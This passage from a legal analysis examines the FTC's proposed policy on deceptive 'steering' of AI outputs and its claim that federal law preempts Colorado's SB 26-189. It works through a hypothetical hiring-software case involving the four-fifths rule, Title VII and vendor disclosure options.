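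ICLE reviewed the companies' terms and policies and found warnings instead of promises. OpenAI has written that "accuracy will never reach 100%." Anthropic tells users not to rely on Claude's outputs without confirming them independently. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its outputs as "for your reference only," xAI tells Grok's users to do their own research, and Google warns against relying on its chatbot Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. ICLE concludes that reasonable consumers have little reason to expect perfect accuracy or complete ideological neutrality.

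The warnings weaken the FTC's theory less than ICLE suggests, because they cover mistakes rather than what a company aims for. Customers who accept a grocer's warning that an old scale sometimes reads a little high or low have not agreed to let the grocer set it to read high. Similarly, "outputs may be inaccurate" does not tell a user that the company chose to make some of them less accurate. Many of these warnings are also in terms of service, which few people read, and ICLE concedes that terms of service cannot always cure a misleading impression.

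The FTC could make a stronger case without the slogans. Under the 1983 letter, selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose. A company that sells a system for answering factual questions therefore implies that the system is designed to answer them correctly, whatever the advertisements say. This would support a case against a company that trained its chatbot to give false dates. But selling the system does not imply a general promise that it serves only the user's aims, and the FTC needs something much closer to that promise for its Colorado example.

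### What reasonable users expect

The FTC admits that an AI system will probably have several aims at once, "some explicit and some implicit," and that this often matches what consumers expect. It must then explain which undisclosed aims surprise consumers, and Sayyed finds no workable way to tell in the proposal. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique, goes further and argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems.

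Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle selectively. Its examples of forbidden aims are equity, historical injustices, avoiding disparate impact and "left-wing ideology," but it exempts refusals for safety or cybersecurity without analyzing what consumers expect. A user who hits an undisclosed safety limit also doesn't get what she asked for. In Sayyed's view, both kinds of design choice require disclosure or neither does, unless the FTC has evidence that consumers expect one and not the other.

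The FTC could reasonably reply, though it does not, that users usually know when a chatbot refuses a request and can look elsewhere, but don't know that anything is missing from a quietly altered answer. That would justify treating open refusals differently from hidden changes, but not treating hidden changes for equity differently from hidden changes for safety. By the FTC's own logic, a company that trained its chatbot to give subtly wrong answers about dangerous chemicals would need to disclose this or have evidence that users expect it.

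The evidence also has little to do with the tools that Colorado regulates. The slogans and the Anthropic study concern chatbots for the general public, while SB 26-189 mainly targets products that employers buy, such as hiring software. The FTC would therefore have to ask what a reasonable employer expects. Human resources staff know that discrimination law applies to hiring, and may well assume that a vendor has tested its rankings for disparate impact. Some buyers would be surprised to learn that it had not. The FTC would need evidence about what these buyers expect, not just about people chatting with Claude.

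### Whether it would matter to them

Materiality is easier for the FTC to show, because it can presume that claims about a product's central characteristics are material. Whether an AI system is trying to answer the question seems central enough, and Sayyed grants that consumers may plausibly care. But in its 1983 letter the FTC also promised "special caution" for implied claims that carry no presumption, and Sayyed wants it to prove materiality case by case, especially if the steering affects only some answers on contested topics.

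Sayyed and ICLE think competition reduces the need for the FTC to act. Under the 1983 letter, the agency should look closely before it brings a case about a cheap product that people buy often and can easily evaluate. Many chatbots are cheap, and users can compare them side by side. ICLE cites Google, which quickly revised its chatbot in 2024 after a public outcry over ideologically charged false outputs.

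Competition works for errors that people can see. Google's users could look at the outputs and object. An employer looking at a list of ranked applicants can't tell how the vendor adjusted the scores, and comparing it with a rival's list would not reveal which vendor had steered its system. Sayyed accepts that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others. Competition is therefore a better argument against suing over chatbots than against suing over hiring software.

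### How the theory compares with earlier AI cases

The FTC presents the proposal as an application of old principles and cites its recent AI cases, which involved company claims that someone could check. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as able to replace a human lawyer, and IntelliVision made claims about the accuracy of its facial recognition software. Free Press argues that the FTC has abandoned this narrow approach and would judge the truth of AI outputs. It quotes Ferguson's own 2024 statement in the DoNotPay case: "Congress has not given us power to regulate AI standing alone."

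The FTC's best answer is that it would still compare a company's claims with its product, and that a company can design the product however it likes if it is open about the design. As a sign of restraint, the proposal also cites the FTC's decision in December 2025 to set aside its order against Rytr, a company that makes an AI writing tool. But to prove that a company has steered away from accuracy, the agency would often need some idea of the accurate answer. This is manageable for a date or a measurement, but a request for marriage advice, one of the uses the FTC mentions, may have many good answers rather than a single correct one.

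Sayyed would limit the theory to claims the FTC can verify, such as claims that a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided certain data. If a vendor advertises software that "never considers sex" but the software uses sex to adjust scores, the FTC could sue the vendor for that false claim today under ordinary deception law. If the vendor had advertised only "better hiring," the FTC would need the broader theory and most of the missing evidence.

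### Where the proposal stands

The FTC voted 2-0 to release the proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, 2026. The docket showed 40 comments by late July, and several of the longer ones arrived after that, on the last day, July 31. Ferguson said in the FTC announcement that the comments would help the agency write a final policy that advances President Trump's goal of expanding American dominance in AI.

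Sayyed asked the FTC to revise the proposal substantially, and Free Press asked the agency to withdraw it. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit ads for sugary foods on children's television. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked that plan as the work of a "great national nanny," and Congress then cut back the agency's powers.

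By early December 2026 the FTC did not appear to have adopted a final version, revised the draft or relied on it in a case. The early October federal actions covered in the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, concern more traditional subjects: car prices, martial arts franchises, contact lenses and hospital bills. In one of them, Ferguson warned 24 health care companies that following Medicare's price transparency rules would not protect them from a deception claim, a principle the FTC also uses against Colorado. Those companies can obey both sets of rules by publishing complete prices. The FTC goes further with Colorado, arguing that Section 5 can displace the state's law altogether.

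## The FTC's claim that federal law overrides Colorado's

The FTC argues for preemption in two sentences. It concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but says the Act does so by implication wherever the two conflict. It then says that any state law requiring AI companies to deceive their customers "obviously conflicts" with the purpose of Section 5. In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) complain that the FTC offers the word "obviously" in place of legal analysis. The FTC is right that if Colorado ordered companies to lie to their customers, Section 5 would override the order. But the groups mainly object that the FTC has not identified any state law that does this.

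### From liability to conflict

The FTC connects Colorado's law to that principle through a chain of four claims:

1. Section 6-1-1707 exposes developers to liability for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their tools.
2. That exposure pressures developers to alter what their tools produce.
3. A developer that alters outputs without telling users deceives them.
4. A state law that requires deception conflicts with Section 5, which therefore preempts it.

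The FTC cites § 6-1-1707 directly for the claim about liability, according to a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC sees no difference on this point between SB 26-189 and the 2024 Act, which helps to explain why it writes in a footnote, quoted by PPC Land, that the new version "poses many of the same concerns."

The FTC is right that a vendor could face liability over its customers' hiring decisions. But the vendor would owe only its share of the damages, only for uses it intended or marketed, and only if the outcome broke existing discrimination law. Public Knowledge and its co-signers write that, given these limits, it is inaccurate to describe SB 26-189 as requiring companies to "suppress accuracy."

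The FTC's wording also gets stronger as its argument proceeds. In a passage that Steptoe quotes, the FTC describes a company "pressured by state law to alter its technology's outputs." In its announcement, it says Colorado's law "appears to coerce" companies. In its sentence on preemption, it refers to a law that "requires" deception. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a post on the legal blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, interprets the FTC as saying that Section 5 can preempt a law that only applies pressure.

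The FTC also makes a narrower claim, that complying with state law is no defense to a deception charge. Public Knowledge and its co-signers accept this, and ICLE suspects that it may be all the FTC means. If only the narrower claim is right, the hiring vendor still has to obey Colorado's law and must find a way to do so without deceiving anyone. If Section 5 preempts Colorado's law, the vendor could leave its rankings alone and raise preemption as a defense when a rejected applicant sued. A judge in Colorado might then have to decide the preemption question without the FTC taking part in the case.

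### Whether a company can obey both laws

Under one test, a state law conflicts with federal law if it is impossible to comply with both. The ACLU (2026) cites a 1963 case about avocados, *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul*. California banned the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil. Federal rules for Florida growers defined maturity by size, weight and picking date, so some fruit that met the federal standard could not be sold in California. The Supreme Court found that growers could comply with both laws by leaving the fruit on the tree longer.

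ICLE contrasts this kind of case with *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), in which the conflict was real. Federal law required manufacturers of generic drugs to use the same warning label as the brand-name drug. Patients sued under state law, claiming the warning was too weak. The manufacturers could not strengthen it on their own, so federal law preempted the claims. They could have asked the FDA, the federal drug regulator, for help, but the Court considered only what they could do independently.

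Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court had ruled against the manufacturer of a brand-name drug. The Court called impossibility "a demanding defense" and reasoned that the company could obey both federal and state law because it could add a stronger warning without waiting for the FDA's approval.

The hiring vendor is in much the same position as the company in *Wyeth*. Suppose it adjusts its software to narrow the gap between men and women, and says so beside every ranking. The adjustment reduces its risk in Colorado, and the disclosure, which it can make without anyone's permission, protects it from the FTC. According to an FTC summary, the agency accepts that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" through truthful representations.

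SB 26-189 does not prohibit a vendor from disclosing its adjustments either. It lets the vendor protect its trade secrets, but it also requires the vendor to tell employers about some later changes. That notice might not be prominent enough for the FTC, but the vendor can give a more prominent one as well. Steptoe and Spencer Fane each identify disclosure as a possible way to comply with both sets of rules.

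The central difficulty for the FTC is that its theory of deception depends on companies not disclosing that they alter their outputs, and Colorado's law does not prohibit that disclosure. To show impossibility, meaning that companies cannot comply with both federal and state law, the FTC would need a state law that required them to alter their outputs and also barred them from saying so.

The vendor can obey both laws by labeling its software, so Colorado doesn't need to argue that the vendor is free to leave the state. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), holding that states can't avoid preemption on the ground that a company could stop selling its product.

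### Whether pressure amounts to a requirement

SB 26-189 does not order anyone to change a model's output, but that alone does not defeat the FTC's claim, because courts often treat the threat of damages as a form of state regulation. In *PLIVA*, patients' lawsuits created the pressure for a stronger warning, and the Court still found a conflict with federal law. The FTC can therefore fairly say that § 6-1-1707 backs up a legal requirement, but that requirement is to avoid unlawful discrimination. A vendor can meet it by fixing a faulty model, warning employers not to use the tool for certain jobs, or openly adjusting scores.

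The Supreme Court rejected a similar equation of pressure with requirement in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005). Texas peanut farmers claimed that a weedkiller had damaged their crops. Federal law barred states from imposing their own labeling requirements on pesticides, and a lower court had rejected the farmers' claims partly because a verdict for them would induce the company to change its label. The Supreme Court wrote that an event that "merely motivates an optional decision is not a requirement." The Court was interpreting an express preemption clause, which the FTC Act lacks, so *Bates* does not settle the question here. But it would be strange for a court to treat inducement alone as a conflict with federal law when Congress wrote no preemption clause.

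ICLE makes the same point about the FTC's prediction that a company might suppress accuracy to avoid liability and then hide that it had done so. ICLE accepts that a company could conceivably respond that way, but says the FTC identifies no law that requires it to. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, another law firm's summary, likewise describes the FTC as raising a "possibility" about what companies "might" do.

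If Section 5 preempted every state law that a company might respond to dishonestly, few state laws would survive. A state tax on sugar could tempt a soft drink company to change its recipe and keep advertising the original taste. The FTC could sue the company for deception, but nobody would say that Section 5 preempts the tax.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) adds that the FTC cites no case of a company deceiving a consumer by trying to comply with a state AI law or with civil rights protections. SB 26-189 could hardly have produced an example, since it has not taken effect, but older discrimination laws have put similar pressure on employers for decades, and the FTC cites no example from those either. The group also worries about how far the FTC's reasoning extends. Section 6-1-1707 relies on existing discrimination law, so an argument against it could equally apply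 to state civil rights laws that do not mention AI.

The FTC would have had a better argument against the 2024 Act, which, as Moriarty notes, did require companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Even under that Act, a company could have taken precautions and disclosed them.

### The FTC's best reply

Federal law can also override a state law when a company could obey both, if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. The ACLU traces this test to *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941). Pennsylvania required immigrants to register with the state every year and carry an identity card. Congress then set up a single national registration system that didn't require them to carry a card. An immigrant could have registered under both systems, but the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania's law was an obstacle to the "full purposes and objectives of Congress."

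Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could use this test to argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because a developer under pressure may make changes it cannot easily explain in full or apply consistently.

This argument has some merit, since Colorado's law might lead to a good deal of deception without requiring any. The hiring vendor might change its training data, remove some variables and give others less weight over several versions of the software. It might then be unable to explain in a line or two how a particular ranking differs from what it would have been without those changes. It would also have reasons not to disclose them. Customers might not want adjusted scores, and a label disclosing an adjustment by sex could become evidence against those customers, because Title VII has barred employers from altering the results of employment tests on the basis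 of sex since 1991.

This is a plausible prediction about vendors, but using it to argue for preemption raises a problem about what Congress wanted. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), which both ICLE and Public Knowledge's group cite, offers a comparison. The federal transportation department had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices because it wanted a mix of them on the road and a gradual introduction of airbags. A driver then sued under local law, arguing that Honda should have installed an airbag. The Court held that such a duty would obstruct the department's plan.

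The FTC can't point to a comparable plan in Section 5. Congress banned deceptive practices in general terms and did not say how a product should balance accuracy against other goals. ICLE cites *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), in which Justice Gorsuch wrote that judges must look for a preemptive purpose "in the text and structure of the statute at issue." Only two other justices joined his opinion, but it reflects a growing distrust of preemption arguments based on a law's broad purposes. Congress has also written disparate impact claims into Title VII. That law mainly binds employers, but it gives them a similar reason to want adjusted software, so it is hard to argue that Congress sees such pressure as an obstacle to honest commerce.

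The obstacle argument raises another problem for the FTC. If vendors can disclose their adjustments, Colorado's law does not obstruct Section 5. If they realistically can't, the FTC's offer to let them cure the deception by disclosure is of little use, and Section 5 comes close to banning the adjustments themselves, which the FTC says it is not doing. Preempting Colorado's law also would not remove the vendor's problem with Title VII, which would still restrict how employers use adjusted scores.

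Spencer Fane warns that a later FTC with the opposite politics could use the same reasoning. If a state prohibited developers from correcting their models for bias, a future commission could claim that consumers expect fair outputs, that the state pressures companies to fall short of that expectation without telling consumers, and that Section 5 preempts the prohibition.

### Whether users already expect compliance

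Disclosure matters only if the adjustment would otherwise mislead someone, and several opponents deny that it would. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that a reasonable consumer expects companies to follow the law, including state laws against discrimination. If so, a vendor that adjusts its software to comply with Colorado's law does what its customers expect, and the state law does not conflict with Section 5's ban on deception.

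The ACLU reaches a similar conclusion from the FTC's own exemptions. The FTC says that consumers do not expect an AI system to produce content clearly outside the First Amendment's protection. Discrimination in hiring is illegal, and the First Amendment does not protect it. The ACLU argues that, by the FTC's logic, consumers would not expect unlawful discriminatory outputs either.

The groups' survey evidence is weaker than their argument because it measures what people want, not what they think companies already do. The ACLU cites a finding that 91% of British adults think AI systems should treat people fairly. EPIC cites a July 2026 poll in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI systems used for jobs, loans and housing do not discriminate. Someone may support such a rule because she suspects that companies aren't already doing what it requires.

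Employers' expectations could also differ by state. An employer in Denver may well assume that its software complies with Colorado's law, while an employer in another state using the same national version might not expect that law to affect its rankings. The FTC would have a better case about the second employer, but a notice could inform both.

### Who decides, and how much the FTC's view counts

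The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) led a comment from 21 attorneys general, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, whose office will enforce SB 26-189. They agree with the FTC that consumers rely on AI companies' statements and that governments can hold the companies to those statements. But they argue that state and federal consumer protection laws have long coexisted, and that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted.

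For the last point, the attorneys general quote *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court stopped the FCC, the federal communications regulator, from dictating part of how states set local telephone rates. An agency "literally has no power to act," the Court wrote, unless Congress gives it that power. In the same decision, the Court accepted that an agency can preempt state law when it acts within its delegated authority, so the attorneys general's version of the rule is a little too broad. In *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* (1982), for example, a federal banking regulation overrode California's limits on a common mortgage clause. Public Knowledge's group points out that the FTC's policy statement, unlike that regulation, would not be binding.

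The attorneys general also contrast Section 5 with the federal law on cigarette labels, which expressly bars certain state requirements. The contrast shows that Congress can write an express preemption clause when it wants one, but it does not rule out implied preemption, which ICLE accepts is possible under the FTC Act.

EPIC likewise argues that a policy statement cannot preempt state law, and that the FTC is trying to get around Congress. But the FTC claims that Section 5 itself preempts conflicting laws. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) worries, more practically, that courts could come to rely on the FTC's nonbinding opinion.

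Courts should not defer to that opinion. Under *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court said it considers an agency's explanation of how state law affects a federal program, but does not defer to the agency's conclusion that federal law preempts state law. The weight of the explanation depends on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is.

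*Wyeth* also suggests how the FTC might fare. The FDA had announced in the introduction to a 2006 rule that federal law preempted many lawsuits over drug labels. The Court gave this statement no weight because the FDA had not given states a chance to comment on it, it was at odds with the evidence of what Congress wanted, and it reversed the agency's long-held position without a reasoned explanation.

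The FTC has done better on procedure, since it asked for comments and heard from 21 attorneys general. It has done worse on thoroughness, offering only two sentences and citing a single case. Consistency is also a problem. EPIC cites a 2021 post on the FTC's business blog that advised companies to aim for "truth, fairness, and equity" when using AI. In a later case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC objected that the company had failed to test the accuracy of a facial recognition system whose errors particularly harmed women and people of color. The FTC can change its position, and the Rite Aid case did not concern preemption. But a court would want to know why the agency now treats an adjustment for fairness, which it once encouraged, as a reason to displace state law.

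TechFreedom (2026) notes another reversal. During Trump's first term, the administration said agencies could not substitute guidance for rules, and the Justice Department promised to stop issuing guidance that purported to bind state governments.

### Earlier disputes over the FTC and state law

The only case the FTC cites for preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), did not involve the FTC. Michigan required natural gas pipeline companies to get the state's approval before issuing long-term securities. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted this requirement because Congress had given a federal energy regulator comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities. ICLE and Public Knowledge's group both object that Section 5 is very different from that law, because it is a general ban in a field where courts usually presume that Congress did not mean to displace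 state law.

Cases that did involve the FTC give its claim limited support. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine sued Philip Morris under the state's consumer protection law for describing cigarettes as "light." The company argued that decades of FTC policy on tar and nicotine claims preempted the suit. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed, partly because the federal government denied that the FTC had any policy authorizing the term "light."

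A federal appeals court limited the FTC more directly in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990). The agency had issued a rule that declared certain state restrictions on optometrists unfair practices. The court struck down the rule, holding that Section 5 covers "persons, partnerships, or corporations," and that a state acting as a sovereign is none of these. The FTC could argue that its current proposal is different because it accuses companies, not Colorado, of deception. But the decision makes it harder to read Section 5 as a general power to review state laws.

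The FTC had more success with the Credit Practices Rule of the 1980s, but unlike the AI proposal, that rule was binding and prohibited specific practices. In *Jones v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the children's online privacy law, which the FTC enforces, did not preempt state claims over the tracking of children.

None of these cases decides whether Section 5 preempts a law like Colorado's. PPC Land reported in July that the theory was untested in court, and the pending lawsuit over Colorado's law began as a constitutional challenge. An FTC case against a vendor might not test the theory either, since the agency could win by proving deception without a ruling on Colorado's law. The question is more likely to arise if a company raises preemption against the state or a claimant, or if the federal government sues Colorado. The ACLU expects courts to require a specific conflict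 between particular laws before they decide. Even a company that won might escape only part of § 6-1-1707, because the FTC claims preemption only "to the extent" of a conflict. The duties to provide documents, notices and human review would remain.

### What Congress has done

Congress could settle the matter by passing a law that expressly preempts state AI laws. Congress had not done so by July 31, 2026, according to EPIC, and does not appear to have done so by early December. The proposed moratoriums met resistance from both parties. EPIC cites letters from 17 Republican governors in June 2025 and from 36 state attorneys general that November.

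Opponents of the FTC's proposal treat those failures as evidence that the agency is claiming a power Congress refused to grant. The failures do show that Congress has not adopted a national AI policy. But Section 5's ban on deceptive practices dates from 1938, and a bill's failure in 2025 can't change what that ban already preempts.

Trump's December 2025 order told the FTC to issue its statement and asked advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. Public Knowledge's group argues that the request for legislation makes sense only because a policy statement cannot preempt state laws. The order also told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Like the FTC, the FCC would have to show that Congress had given it the power to preempt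 them.

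## A hiring tool under both sets of rules, and what law firms advise

Neither Congress nor a court has settled whether Section 5 displaces any part of Colorado's law, so companies have to plan for both. A hypothetical case helps show where the two conflict. A Denver employer uses a vendor's software to screen 500 men and 500 women, all Colorado residents, for a sales job. The software scores each application, and everyone with 70 points or more gets an interview, which comes to 150 men (30%) and 90 women (18%). The vendor advertises the software as finding "the best candidates," and nobody yet knows why the women score lower.

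### The four-fifths rule

The women's selection rate is 0.6 times the men's. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of their guidelines on hiring tests. To reach 0.8 without inviting fewer men, the employer would have to invite 120 women (24%), 30 more than the software selected. If the employer has time for only 240 interviews, it would have to invite about 133 men and 107 women, and 17 men would lose their interviews.

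The four-fifths rule is only a rough screen. If two of ten men and one of ten women get interviews, the ratio is 0.5, but one person accounts for the difference. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance, often asking whether a gap exceeds about two standard deviations. The gap here is about 4.4 standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If 120 women were invited, the gap would still be about 2.1, so an employer that exactly met the four-fifths threshold could face a claim.

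A low ratio also doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. Ogletree (2026) explains that once a claimant shows a particular practice causes a disparate impact, Title VII requires the employer to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its needs with less impact. If the software measures skills that the sales job requires, the employer might be able to defend using it even with a ratio of 0.6.

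The federal government is abandoning the guidelines behind the rule. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in a June opinion that the EEOC's regulations on affirmative action and on validation studies (which check whether a hiring test predicts performance) are unlawful. The Justice Department said the guidelines had "pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination," which resembles the FTC's complaint about Colorado. According to Ogletree, the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective in January 2027, when SB 26-189 also takes effect. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review.

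The employer still can't ignore the gap. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in the law. Title VII still contains its disparate impact provisions, and private claimants can sue under them whatever the EEOC does. Ogletree adds that employers would lose an officially approved way to prove that a test is job-related, but would still have to prove it.

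### Four ways to respond

The table compares four things the companies could do about the gap. The last two columns are based on the assumptions that the FTC's theory of deception is right and that the vendor made any change itself.

| Response | Colorado law | Title VII | Section 5, employers not told | Section 5, employers told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the software alone | Allowed, but a discrimination claim is possible | Employer may have to prove the screening is job-related | No steering | No steering |
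| Drop an irrelevant input | Lowers the risk | Easiest change to defend | Probably no deception | No deception |
| Retrain to narrow the gap | Lowers the risk, but the vendor must normally notify employers | Unsettled | Likely deception | Probably no deception if the notice is prominent |
| Set a lower cut-off for women | Probably discriminates against men | Prohibited | Likely deception | Probably no deception, but still prohibited |

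**Leaving the software alone.** SB 26-189 does not require anyone to close the gap. But the vendor must tell employers about the software's known limitations and risks, and once it knows about the 30% and 18% figures, it would struggle to justify leaving them out. The employer must explain the software's role to the 760 people it turned down. Both companies could also still face a discrimination claim if Colorado's law covers unintended impact by sex in hiring.

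The FTC's theory poses no problem here, since the vendor has not steered anything. But if the vendor advertised the software as "bias-free" while knowing about the gap, the FTC could challenge that claim under ordinary deception law. It could also bring a challenge under that law if the scores did not help to find good salespeople.

**Dropping an irrelevant input.** Suppose the vendor discovers that the software gives extra points to applicants who mention ice hockey, which has nothing to do with sales. The software learned to do this from the records of past employees, who were mostly men. Without those points, the top 240 applicants are 140 men and 100 women. The ratio rises to 0.71, still below four-fifths.

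Removing the hockey points is the easiest change to defend under Title VII, because the software judges everyone by the same criteria and loses nothing useful. Keeping them would be riskier. The Office of Legal Counsel wants claimants to identify an available alternative that has less impact and is "equally effective" for the employer's purpose, and the software without the hockey points would meet even that strict test.

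Dropping hockey as an input should also be safe under the FTC's theory, because the employer wants good salespeople and removing a useless input serves no other aim. The vendor may have acted mainly to reduce its legal risk, but the FTC says motives are irrelevant, and that ought to help a company as well as hurt it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, is more cautious. It tells lenders and their vendors to consider whether their bias testing and output adjustments "could be characterized as 'suppressing accuracy.'" Testing alone cannot be steering, because it leaves the output unchanged. To defend the adjustment, the vendor should keep the evidence that hockey did not predict sales.

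To narrow the gap, the vendor could instead retrain the software with a penalty for selecting men and women at different rates. The new version would not see an applicant's sex and would apply one formula to everyone, but the vendor would have used data about sex to choose that formula. It might, for example, select 133 men and 107 women from a similar pool. Depending on the data, it could predict sales performance better or worse than before.

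Federal law is unsettled on this. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering test results on the basis of sex (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l)). The vendor could argue that it built a new test and altered nobody's results. A man who would have been interviewed under the old version could argue that the vendor still altered results by sex, but at an earlier stage.

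*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) suggests that the vendor would be safer retraining the software for the next round of hiring than rescoring the 1,000 people who have already applied. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had passed at about twice the rate of minority candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the gap in pass rates did not give the city a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court also said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone.

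The current administration may be less accepting of retraining. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders object that the June opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia joined, and leaves out how the majority reconciled the two kinds of discrimination claim. In July the EEOC also rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which described when employers could take sex or race into account to correct an imbalance. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

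The FTC's theory also matters most when the vendor retrains the software. If the vendor doesn't disclose the retraining and keeps advertising "the best candidates," the FTC could argue that employers are paying for a ranking by merit and getting one with a second, hidden aim. The vendor might answer that the old scores never measured merit alone, since the software learned them from past managers' ratings. ZwillGen similarly criticizes the FTC for misunderstanding what "accurate" means in an AI system. The vendor could avoid most of this argument by stating beside each ranking, "We trained this software to reduce the difference between the rates at which it selects men and women."

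A vendor that secretly retrained software already on the market to avoid liability under § 6-1-1707 would probably break Colorado's law too, because another section requires vendors to notify employers of material updates. That requirement weakens the FTC's claim that Colorado drives companies to conceal what they do. The two sets of rules don't fully overlap, because Colorado lets vendors put the details in public release notes if they tell each employer about the notes directly, and the FTC might not find that prominent enough.

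**Setting a lower cut-off for women.** The vendor could leave the scores alone and have the software select women with 65 points, raising the number of women selected to 120. Section 2000e-2(l) prohibits this almost explicitly, with no exception for good intentions or business necessity. Telling employers about the lower cut-off might satisfy the FTC, but an employer who used it would still be breaking federal law, and the notice would help prove it. A man rejected with 67 points could also sue under Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act, and SB 26-189 would give the employer no defense.

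That provision of Title VII does not mention disability, and federal law sometimes requires an employer to change a test for a disabled applicant. The provision also applies less clearly to vendors than to employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, however, the court let claims proceed on the theory that a software company had acted as the employers' agent.

### Who would be deceived

SB 26-189 protects job applicants, whom the Colorado General Assembly counts as consumers, while the FTC's theory concerns the people who use an AI system. In this case the employer, not the applicants, buys the software, gives it instructions and sees its rankings.

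The employer is therefore the more natural victim of any deception, and the FTC can treat a business as a consumer. According to PPC Land, the proposal cites a case against Air AI over its claims about a conversational AI product that businesses buy for customer service. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) also addresses its advice on the proposal to developers and their "enterprise customers."

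If the employer is the consumer, the vendor can meet the FTC's demand for disclosure by telling employers about the adjustment, without notifying every applicant. The vendor could also let each employer decide whether to turn the adjustment on. The adjustment would then be one of the user's objectives, and the FTC would seem to have little basis for calling it deceptive. But an employer that chose the setting would find it harder to convince a court that it didn't know sex was used in the software's design.

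Human resources departments know about discrimination law, but the vendor should not assume that every employer therefore expects an adjustment. Spencer Fane notes that, in the FTC's view, misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough. A small company hiring its first salesperson might take "the best candidates" literally.

An applicant could be deceived in a different way, by the employer's own statements. If the employer knew about the hockey points but promised on its website that the software "looks only at your qualifications," the promise would be false and might affect whether people applied. The FTC would not need its new theory to bring a claim over that promise. Without such a promise, applicants would have little basis for a deception claim and would do better to rely on discrimination law and on the notices and human review that Colorado requires.

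### What the law firms agree on

The advice law firms published on the proposal in July can sound contradictory because the firms address different questions. Arnold & Porter, considering whether SB 26-189 will survive, wrote on July 23 that the FTC's view puts the law "in a state of uncertainty." McDermott, considering what the law requires now, saw no preemption and no change in companies' duties on July 31. Both tell clients to prepare for January 1, 2027, although McDermott adds that the state has agreed to hold off on enforcement while it writes its rules and a court considers a challenge to the law.

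McDermott's advice is the better guide for the employer in Denver. A company that skipped its notices to applicants because of the FTC's proposal would be relying on a nonbinding draft and on a preemption argument that does not target the notices.

The firms' practical advice overlaps in four areas:

- **List the tools.** Arnold & Porter and McDermott both advise companies to find every system that affects a covered decision, including conventional scoring tools that nobody sells as AI. Both would start with hiring, where Colorado's law overlaps with other states' laws.
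- **Write down the intended uses.** If the vendor's documents say that the software is for screening sales applicants, and the employer uses it to choose whom to lay off, those documents become the vendor's main protection against liability under § 6-1-1707.
- **Record the reasons for changing outputs.** Arnold & Porter wants developers to be able to show that they made changes for "disclosed, legitimate reasons." McDermott says that good documentation helps to explain a change as legitimate "rather than evasive."
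- **Check the marketing.** Steptoe asks whether a company's public statements about accuracy match what it designed the model to do. Spencer Fane suggests listing the goals a system pursues and comparing them with the goals the company has advertised.

The vendor in the example could do most of this in a short file that records the original gap, the tests on the hockey points, the date of the retraining and its effect on predictions, and the notice sent to employers. It should also reconsider the phrase "the best candidates" in its slogan, because a plainer description of what the software measures would avoid an argument over that claim.

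Arnold & Porter also warns employers against counting on Colorado's 60-day cure period and recommends preparing the notices and choosing the human reviewers before the law takes effect. With 760 rejections from one job posting, the employer would need to know in advance who will handle requests for review.

### Where they differ

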